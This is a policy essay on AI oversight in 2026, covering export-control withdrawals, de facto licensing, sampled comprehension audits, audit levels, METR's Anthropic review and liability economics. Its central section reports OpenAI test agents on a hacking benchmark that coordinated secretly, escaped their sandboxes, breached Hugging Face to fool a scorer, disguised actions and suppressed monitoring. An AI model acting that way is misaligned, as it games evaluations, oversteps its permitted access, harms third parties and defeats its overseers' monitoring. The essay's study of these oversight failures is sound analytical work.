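Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the newly released Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. The government had not run a formal test or set a threshold for how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic restored the models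 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department appears to have treated foreigners' access to the model as an export of controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the model's future answers did not exist yet, and that the department had said potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. The department could have tried to control the models themselves, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

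On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. Although the order described participation as voluntary, OpenAI had good reason to consult the government before release, because a competitor had lost its best models two weeks earlier.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary in name only. Lawfare, a legal publication, reached a similar conclusion in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration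 was still refusing to release details.

NYU Stern's analysis is more favourable, at least about the test, and argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. That seems right, and such a benchmark would also make the government less dependent on developers' classifications of their own models. But developers cannot prepare for a threshold they do not know, or easily challenge a decision whose reasons are secret, whereas ethics boards at least work from published criteria.

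The federal checks also begin late in a model's development. By the time a company offers the government 30 days of access, it has already trained the model, and its staff and automated agents may have been using it for months.

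## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a federal check before release would not have covered that model. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. A week later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

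### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block hacking in its public products, because the filters would have hidden the models' full abilities.

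Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but it gave the agents access to a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some had large enough budgets to run for days.

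### From the first messages to disclosure

The trouble began two months before the break-in, while OpenAI was still training the research model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the shared service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
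| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed their role on 21 July |

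Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which helped the companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

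### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them tasks.

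The agents were apparently trying to get a better score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

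OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, and its August technical report still emphasized that explanation most. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive, which matters for redesigning the test because hiding the solutions better would not remove it.

The investigators worked from about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI first planned to give them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine of its researchers during the investigation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

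They needed that access because nobody could have read so much text in six days. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying, but could not rule that out.

The investigation had other limits:

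- At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained actions that agents had disguised. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.
- The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the incident. These did not cover whether it was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.
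- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators noted that it had removed some details of how it trained and used the research model, but said that it had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI chose its own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and it also chose what the auditors could examine. They still published findings that differed from the company's account.

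### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and admits that earlier signs should have brought a faster response. The company made several changes to how it runs such tests:

- Automated monitors must read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI already had such monitors, but had not run them on these tests.
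- When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Clearer rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Sandboxes for riskier work are more isolated from the internet and from other internal systems.

OpenAI also paused some of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. The new rules strengthen internal approval but do not require anyone outside the company to approve a dangerous test.

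OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

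### The states' response

On 4 August, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could control them, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Like prior approval, this would have put the burden of proof on the company, but it was only a request.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

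The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI then allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the state learned less about OpenAI's tests than three invited researchers did, despite its legal powers.

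California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money that people lost, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the penalty would be $200,000, half the value of the model access that the outside investigators used. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

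### Whether a reviewer would have foreseen it

None of the rules for human subjects or AI described so far would have required OpenAI to get outside permission for this test. The closest model is a biosafety committee, which must also protect people outside the laboratory.

A similar committee for AI could have seen that OpenAI planned to run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test with safeguards off, a shared service the agents could reach, and no monitor reading their reasoning. It could not have predicted which unknown software flaws the agents would find, or that they would attack Hugging Face. A competent reviewer might well have asked for a monitor and a rule for stopping the test. But that is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure.

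By 7 July, a reviewer needed much less foresight, because agents had already contacted one another, reached the internet and taken over the shared service. OpenAI had to approve the restart, and did so after fixing the flaw that had let the agents take control. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other staff had seen it in May and June. An outside committee would have been no better informed unless it could see the records of earlier runs and question the staff who had investigated them.

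### Whether an audit would have come in time

Agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers less than four days after the restart. If auditors had examined every experiment once a year at a random time, they would have had about a 1% chance of arriving during those four days. At the 1.1% audit rate of the median accredited research institution, the chance would have been about 1 in 8,000.

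Checking a random sample of transcripts while the agents were running would have worked much better. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents. The 1,200 on the message board would have made up 4% of them, so a random sample of 74 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. But only 76 agents had posted on the board in its first six hours, so an auditor at that point would have needed about 1,180 transcripts for the same chance. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so only an automated system could have checked them in time, which would have made auditing much the same as monitoring.

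Auditors would have had more time in June, but OpenAI's staff had already found the main warning signs by then. When responders traced the alert of 27 June, they saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network, yet they advised that the test could continue. An auditor would have made a difference only if they had recognised the danger and had the power to stop the test.

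The logs were much more useful afterwards. Hugging Face used the agents' logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of their actions. Investigators learned from the transcripts why the agents had attacked, which they could not have learned from the damaged servers alone. OpenAI also searched its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for similar cheating, so it can now try to train later models differently. Automated systems, rather than the people under investigation, had recorded most of this evidence, but such records need protection too, because the agents tried to disguise their actions.

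### What the companies could repair

Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, began rebuilding the systems they had compromised, and reported the software flaws to the maker of the shared service. It also disabled and encrypted the research model and stopped training models derived from it.

The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and some had copied private test data into a public dataset. The companies could not make the copied data private again, and deleting the public copy would not prove that nobody else had kept one.

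The damage might have been much worse if the agents had been pursuing a different goal. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and those that remained had found little to help them fool the scorer. The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers for almost two days before it locked them out on 13 July.

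## Sampled audits proposed for AI laboratories

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its importance. Such gaps in understanding may become more common as AI does more of the research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing at least 75% of their new code. They propose that auditors pick a sample of a laboratory's work and question the people responsible for it. If those people can't explain the work, the laboratory would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it.

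No AI laboratory has tried sampled audits. Other researchers have designed training records that an inspector could check later, but those aren't ready for use either. For now, outside auditors see only what a company agrees to show them.

### What the auditors would pick

Auditors would examine "contributions", meaningful pieces of research or development that change the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the laboratory trains its models. A single contribution might consist of hundreds of code changes or the work of hundreds of AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, including any part done by AI.

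The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months and could see its code, plans and use of computing power. They would carry out a fixed number of audits, with wide discretion over what to audit. They would choose some audits at random, so that the results could reveal trends, and others to cover every part of the organisation. They would also respond to warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while colleagues comment less on its code. After reading the records, they could drop an audit if the risk looked low or the staff had clearly engaged with the work, but they would have to complete the random ones.

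Bodkin and colleagues measured one of these warning signs in public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor almost tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as a sign of declining attention, but the rate would also have fallen to about a third if reviewers had written as many comments as before while the amount of code tripled. Each line probably gets less attention now, even if reviewers are working as hard as ever.

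### An oral examination without AI help

The team would first hear about the audit when the auditors scheduled a meeting, leaving too little time to learn work it had never understood. The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one person present must be able to answer questions about it. The team must thoroughly understand its design, how the software behaves and how the work proceeded, and must know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. Auditors judge what people understood when they did the work, so answers learned afterwards don't count.

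In one of the paper's invented examples, a team's program trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader says the program leaves it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could choose an unfinished version as the best. The team fails the audit, although nobody knows whether this has ever happened.

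In a second example, an engineer repeats a test that gave a strange result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify discarding the first run, but the team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer can explain what happened and what might have caused it.

Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical parts, or gaps left by a colleague who has quit, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. If the team doesn't meet the auditors in time, its work goes on hold until it does.

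### What a failure would stop

The team could ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board could order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team time to study. Any restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

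If a contribution failed an audit, the laboratory would have to pause the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal testing. The pause would end once auditors verified that the team had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly, or failed on a critical system, would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

Nobody would face discipline or a worse performance review for failing an audit. The company would suffer most, since it could lose weeks in a race with its competitors. That delay might well outweigh the staff time it saved by not reading the code, so the threat of delay could deter companies even at a modest audit rate. The threat would also give managers a strong reason to pressure the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may be lenient,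 and suggest mandatory audits by auditors the laboratory doesn't choose. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports that suggestion.

The pause would usually come too late to affect the experiment. At Stanford University, by contrast, an AI funding programme held back grant money until a panel had discussed each project's risks to society with the researchers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that this Ethics and Society Review covered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced their project's design. A company that pays for its own research would have to create such a checkpoint itself.

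### How many audits are enough

The proposal's sampling figures follow from the detection formula used for ethics audits:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest number that gives good confidence of detecting a systematic loss of understanding. But at a 25% failure rate, staff already no longer understand a quarter of their work. One failure in 17 audits wouldn't show that the rate was that high, because a laboratory with a 5% failure rate would produce at least one failure 58% of the time. If all 17 teams passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%. At low failure rates, the proposal relies on warning signs to find problems early.

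The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. They probably aren't, since a team that stops reading its agents' code is likely to stop reading most of it. This doesn't matter if auditors draw each contribution at random from the whole laboratory, because every draw still has a 25% chance of being a failure. But if they take several contributions from each of a few teams, they can miss the teams with most of the failures. The table compares the two methods for 17 audits in a laboratory with many teams of equal size and an overall failure rate of 25%.

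| Where the failures are | Chance of finding one: whole laboratory | Chance of finding one: four random teams |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 99% | 99% |
| Half the teams fail on half their work | 99% | 92% |
| A quarter of the teams fail on all their work | 99% | 68% |

Auditors need to know a team's systems well before they can question the team, so they would be tempted to concentrate on a few teams. Spreading the audits across many teams avoids this but takes more preparation.

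Auditors' mistakes may be related too. If auditors miss one failure in five, and each miss is independent of the others, 17 audits still have a 98% chance of finding at least one failure. But if there is a 20% chance that staff have learned to rehearse answers that fool every auditor, even a thousand audits couldn't raise the chance of detection above 80%.

### What a pilot could find out

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial in which two outside auditors conduct 22 audits over three months. The laboratory would review the findings but would not have to stop any work. They estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the laboratory. The auditors would spend about 45 hours on each audit, compared with 70 hours for an FDA inspection of a US trial site. At the same pace, the 90 audits needed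 to detect a 5% failure rate would occupy about eight full-time auditors for a quarter.

One test of success is whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but both auditors could still be wrong, just as a decision tool and an ethics board can agree on a wrong classification. If the audits find few gaps, either the staff understand their work or the method misses gaps, and the pilot can't show which. The organisers could find out by including some volunteers who had deliberately approved AI-written code without reading it. GAO ran a similar test when it sent ethics boards a study of a device that didn't exist.

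The July break-in suggests that these audits could help prevent some incidents but miss others. Leaders who couldn't explain what the agents had been doing on the shared service might have failed an examination before the restart, and the resulting pause would have covered internal tests. But the staff who investigated the June alert might have passed, because their advice to continue the test showed poor judgement more than poor understanding. Auditors would also have had to select that restart from everything else the laboratory was doing and prepare for the meeting before the tests resumed.

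### Training records that an inspector can check

Comprehension audits can also miss secret projects. Bodkin and colleagues expect that a laboratory would notice any project large enough to need a lot of computing power, but an outside auditor would have to trust the laboratory's own accounts. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check such accounts using the chips themselves. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

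1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must match each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The two sides re-run parts of the training to check that the transcript would really have produced the snapshot.

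Governments would also track chip sales so a developer couldn't hide chips from the inspectors. To protect trade secrets, the developer would mostly hand over hashes, which are short codes that don't reveal the underlying data but change if anyone alters it.

Sampling works much better for this task than for finding one reckless study among 1,721, because a large training run leaves evidence on thousands of chips. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips and left a snapshot on each, inspectors would need to check only 299 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of detecting the run.

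Shavit presented this as an outline with several unsolved technical problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and small training runs would go undetected. Because inspectors would be looking for runs from the past few months, someone could copy a forbidden model and start using it elsewhere before they discovered the run.

Shavit had governments in mind as inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving similar records to private auditors and tracking all significant use of computing power, including running finished models. The wider scope matters because weight snapshots show which model was on a chip but not what it did there. In July, investigators needed the agents' transcripts to learn why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

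The technology for these plans isn't ready yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors might be able to use cryptographic proof of training by early 2027, if large investments began soon. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in tests of a secure system that lets outsiders evaluate a model while both sides keep their secrets, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Until auditors have better tools, they will probably have to take a company's word for how it uses its computing power.

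### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also sorted possible audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an outsider can rely on the result. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are as of January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
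| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Small secret runs; deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

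They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Comprehension audits would need roughly the access that AAL-2 gives auditors. At AAL-3, auditors could examine anything in the company, someone other than the company would pay them, and an oversight body would receive their reports uncensored. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors would expect to detect violations of the main safety claims before those violations did significant harm.

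Even several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that trains the most advanced models. The harder problems are that the necessary technology is missing and that companies are reluctant to reveal their secrets.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, which also took part in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, ran a much longer study at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

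METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The study's length and use of internal records resemble AAL-2, but auditors at that level would also test the models and repeat some of the company's own evaluations.

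Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the central estimate is right, an auditor who visits once a year now has to catch up on about as much progress as used to take two years.

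METR also checked Anthropic's claims about itself. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa, the company added in a private version that it might plausibly have passed that mark overall, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

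A company that decides whether it has reached a threshold is classifying its own work, like a researcher who decides that their own study is exempt. METR could question the decision because it had read the private report. It had also shown in May that it was willing to disagree, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence (METR, 2026).

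### Evidence the public could not see

Readers can't check METR's main conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

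Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had been more comfortable with cuts a year earlier, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and censored versions of a report and judged the cuts justified on balance.

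Anthropic's reason is partly persuasive, because a public account of how to speed up AI research could speed it up everywhere. But the same cuts also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular cut served. The FDA also blacks out much of what it releases about trial inspections, but its officials have seen the full evidence and can act on it, whereas METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything.

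Someone with more authority could read the full version without making it public. Brundage and colleagues propose sending uncensored audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

While the study was still under way, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Auditors with such access could carry out comprehension audits, but neither company has agreed to let outsiders test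 what its staff understand.

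## When the harm cannot be undone

METR could not make Anthropic slow down. An auditor backed by legal penalties would have more influence, but penalties are less effective when a harm is too large to pay for or cannot be repaired. Economists have studied this problem in accident law, where a government can let injured people sue afterwards (liability) or set safety rules that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt (regulation). The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984).

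After-the-fact audits can lead to a penalty for unsafe conduct before anyone gets hurt, but they don't stop the conduct from starting.

### Four factors, applied to an AI developer

Shavell's choice between liability and regulation depends on four things:

- who knows more about the activity's benefits, dangers and possible precautions
- whether those who cause harm can pay for it
- whether they are likely to face a lawsuit
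- how much each system costs to run

In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) applied the four factors to OpenAI's chatbot. He thinks AI developers probably know more than regulators about which precautions are available and what they cost, because the technology changes quickly. That favours liability, which leaves the decision to the developers. But developers who know what a precaution costs may not know how an untried experiment will end. OpenAI's leaders, for example, restarted their hacking tests in July 2026 without understanding what the agents had already done.

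In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Because society depends heavily on developers to find those risks, he considers liability inadequate on its own and in some ways perverse.

Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. In Sarel's main example, a lawyer copies a chatbot's mistake into a court document, and a large company could easily compensate the lawyer's client. But an AI-designed epidemic could cost more than any developer is worth.

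Injurers tend to escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Hugging Face learned who was behind the July break-in only because OpenAI recognised its own agents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives a standard correction for cases where some injurers escape, which is to multiply the damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the injurer is held liable. An injurer with a one-in-four chance of being held liable would pay four times the harm. The correction stops working once the multiplied damages exceed what the injurer owns.

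Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt, while regulators must deal with harmless activities too. Still, Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Sarel adds that AI regulation would be especially expensive because developers can move their servers to another country. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so auditing them would cost little compared with the harm at stake. The cost argument for liability is much stronger for universities, which run thousands of surveys that can do little damage.

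Sarel concludes that three of the four factors tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, and that the fourth, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, favours it only if the law can make escape less likely. This seems right for everyday mistakes. For a catastrophe, the responsible party's inability to pay for the harm probably outweighs the other factors. Shavell himself thought that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

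### A firm that cannot pay

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company can't lose more than its $100 million, so it treats any larger accident as if the losses were only $100 million.

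An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it has $1 billion and can save $20 million by not isolating an experiment, but this would create a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm.

expected harm to everyone = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

expected loss to the firm = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

The firm expects to gain $10 million, so it proceeds. If we include the harm to other people, the decision costs society $80 million on average.

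Let *b* be the benefit of an activity, *x* the cost of care, *p* the chance of an accident, *L* the loss and *y* the firm's assets. The activity is worthwhile for society only if *b* > *x* + *pL*. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, and that cares only about averages, uses the same test when its assets cover the loss. When *L* is larger than *y*, the firm can pay only *y*, so it proceeds whenever *b* > *x* + *py*.

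| Firm's assets | Expected loss from liability | Net gain from skipping the isolation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $19 million | Skip it |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Skip it |
| $2 billion | $20 million | Zero | Either |
| $5 billion | $50 million | −$30 million | Isolate the experiment |
| $10 billion | $100 million | −$80 million | Isolate the experiment |

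A firm with more than $2 billion would therefore isolate the experiment, even if it couldn't pay for the whole accident. But it would still spend too little on other precautions. Halving the 1% risk is worth $50 million to society, but only $12.5 million to a firm with $2.5 billion.

The legal rule also matters. Strict liability makes firms pay for every accident they cause, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. If a precaution costs $8 million and halves the 1% risk, the firm with $1 billion won't buy it under strict liability, because it saves only $5 million in expected damages. Under negligence, the firm will buy it if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because avoiding all liability saves $10 million. But a court can apply this rule only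 if it knows what counts as reasonable care, which is hard to say for an experiment nobody has tried.

Audits can help because a penalty for unsafe conduct doesn't have to match the possible harm. The firm can afford a $100 million fine, and by the deterrence condition, the threat of that fine would make it isolate the experiment if the chance of detection were above 20%. Lawsuits alone can't deter the firm, because it faces one only in the 1% of cases where the accident happens. If the threat of a fine doesn't deter the firm either, an audit after the accident is too late to prevent the harm.

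### The value of waiting

Liability calculations leave out the possibility of learning more before acting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. They showed that preservation has an extra value because it keeps open the option to build later, whereas building permanently destroys the wilderness. This holds even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

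Delaying an irreversible decision can have extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by the delay. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and people can learn something while they wait.

Suppose a company wants to publish a new model. The model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $300 million in benefits, and a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in harm. Testing it for six months first would cost $30 million.

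| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to withdraw it | $70 million |
| Wait, with a test that always detects a harmful model | $240 million |
| Wait, with a test that detects 60% of harmful models | $160 million |
| Wait, with a test that reveals nothing | $40 million |
| Release now, and withdraw a harmful model after $100 million of damage | $260 million |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour publishing at once, because the expected benefit is positive. Waiting is worth much more if the test works reasonably well. But if the company can withdraw a bad model early, publishing at once is better than waiting for even a perfect test. The chance that the model is harmful is 10% in every row, so the case for approval in advance depends on how much damage people can still prevent after publication.

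Waiting can also do permanent harm, as it did to the patients who died while a consent form delayed the ISIS-2 heart attack trial. If a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, one company's delay protects hardly anyone.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They find that taxing developers for the harm their systems are expected to cause does not produce the best outcome for society, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes. In their model, the regulator achieves the best outcome by choosing whether to release a system immediately or experiment with it in a sandbox first, then using what it learns from any experiment to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This relies on the experiment being safe, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging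 Face during a sandboxed test.

### Which AI experiments cannot be undone

People most often describe three activities as irreversible: publishing a model's weights, letting AI agents act on open networks, and leaving AI to develop its own successors. The evidence is strongest for publishing weights.

Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta could not recall the copies, but a company can withdraw a model that people use only through its servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

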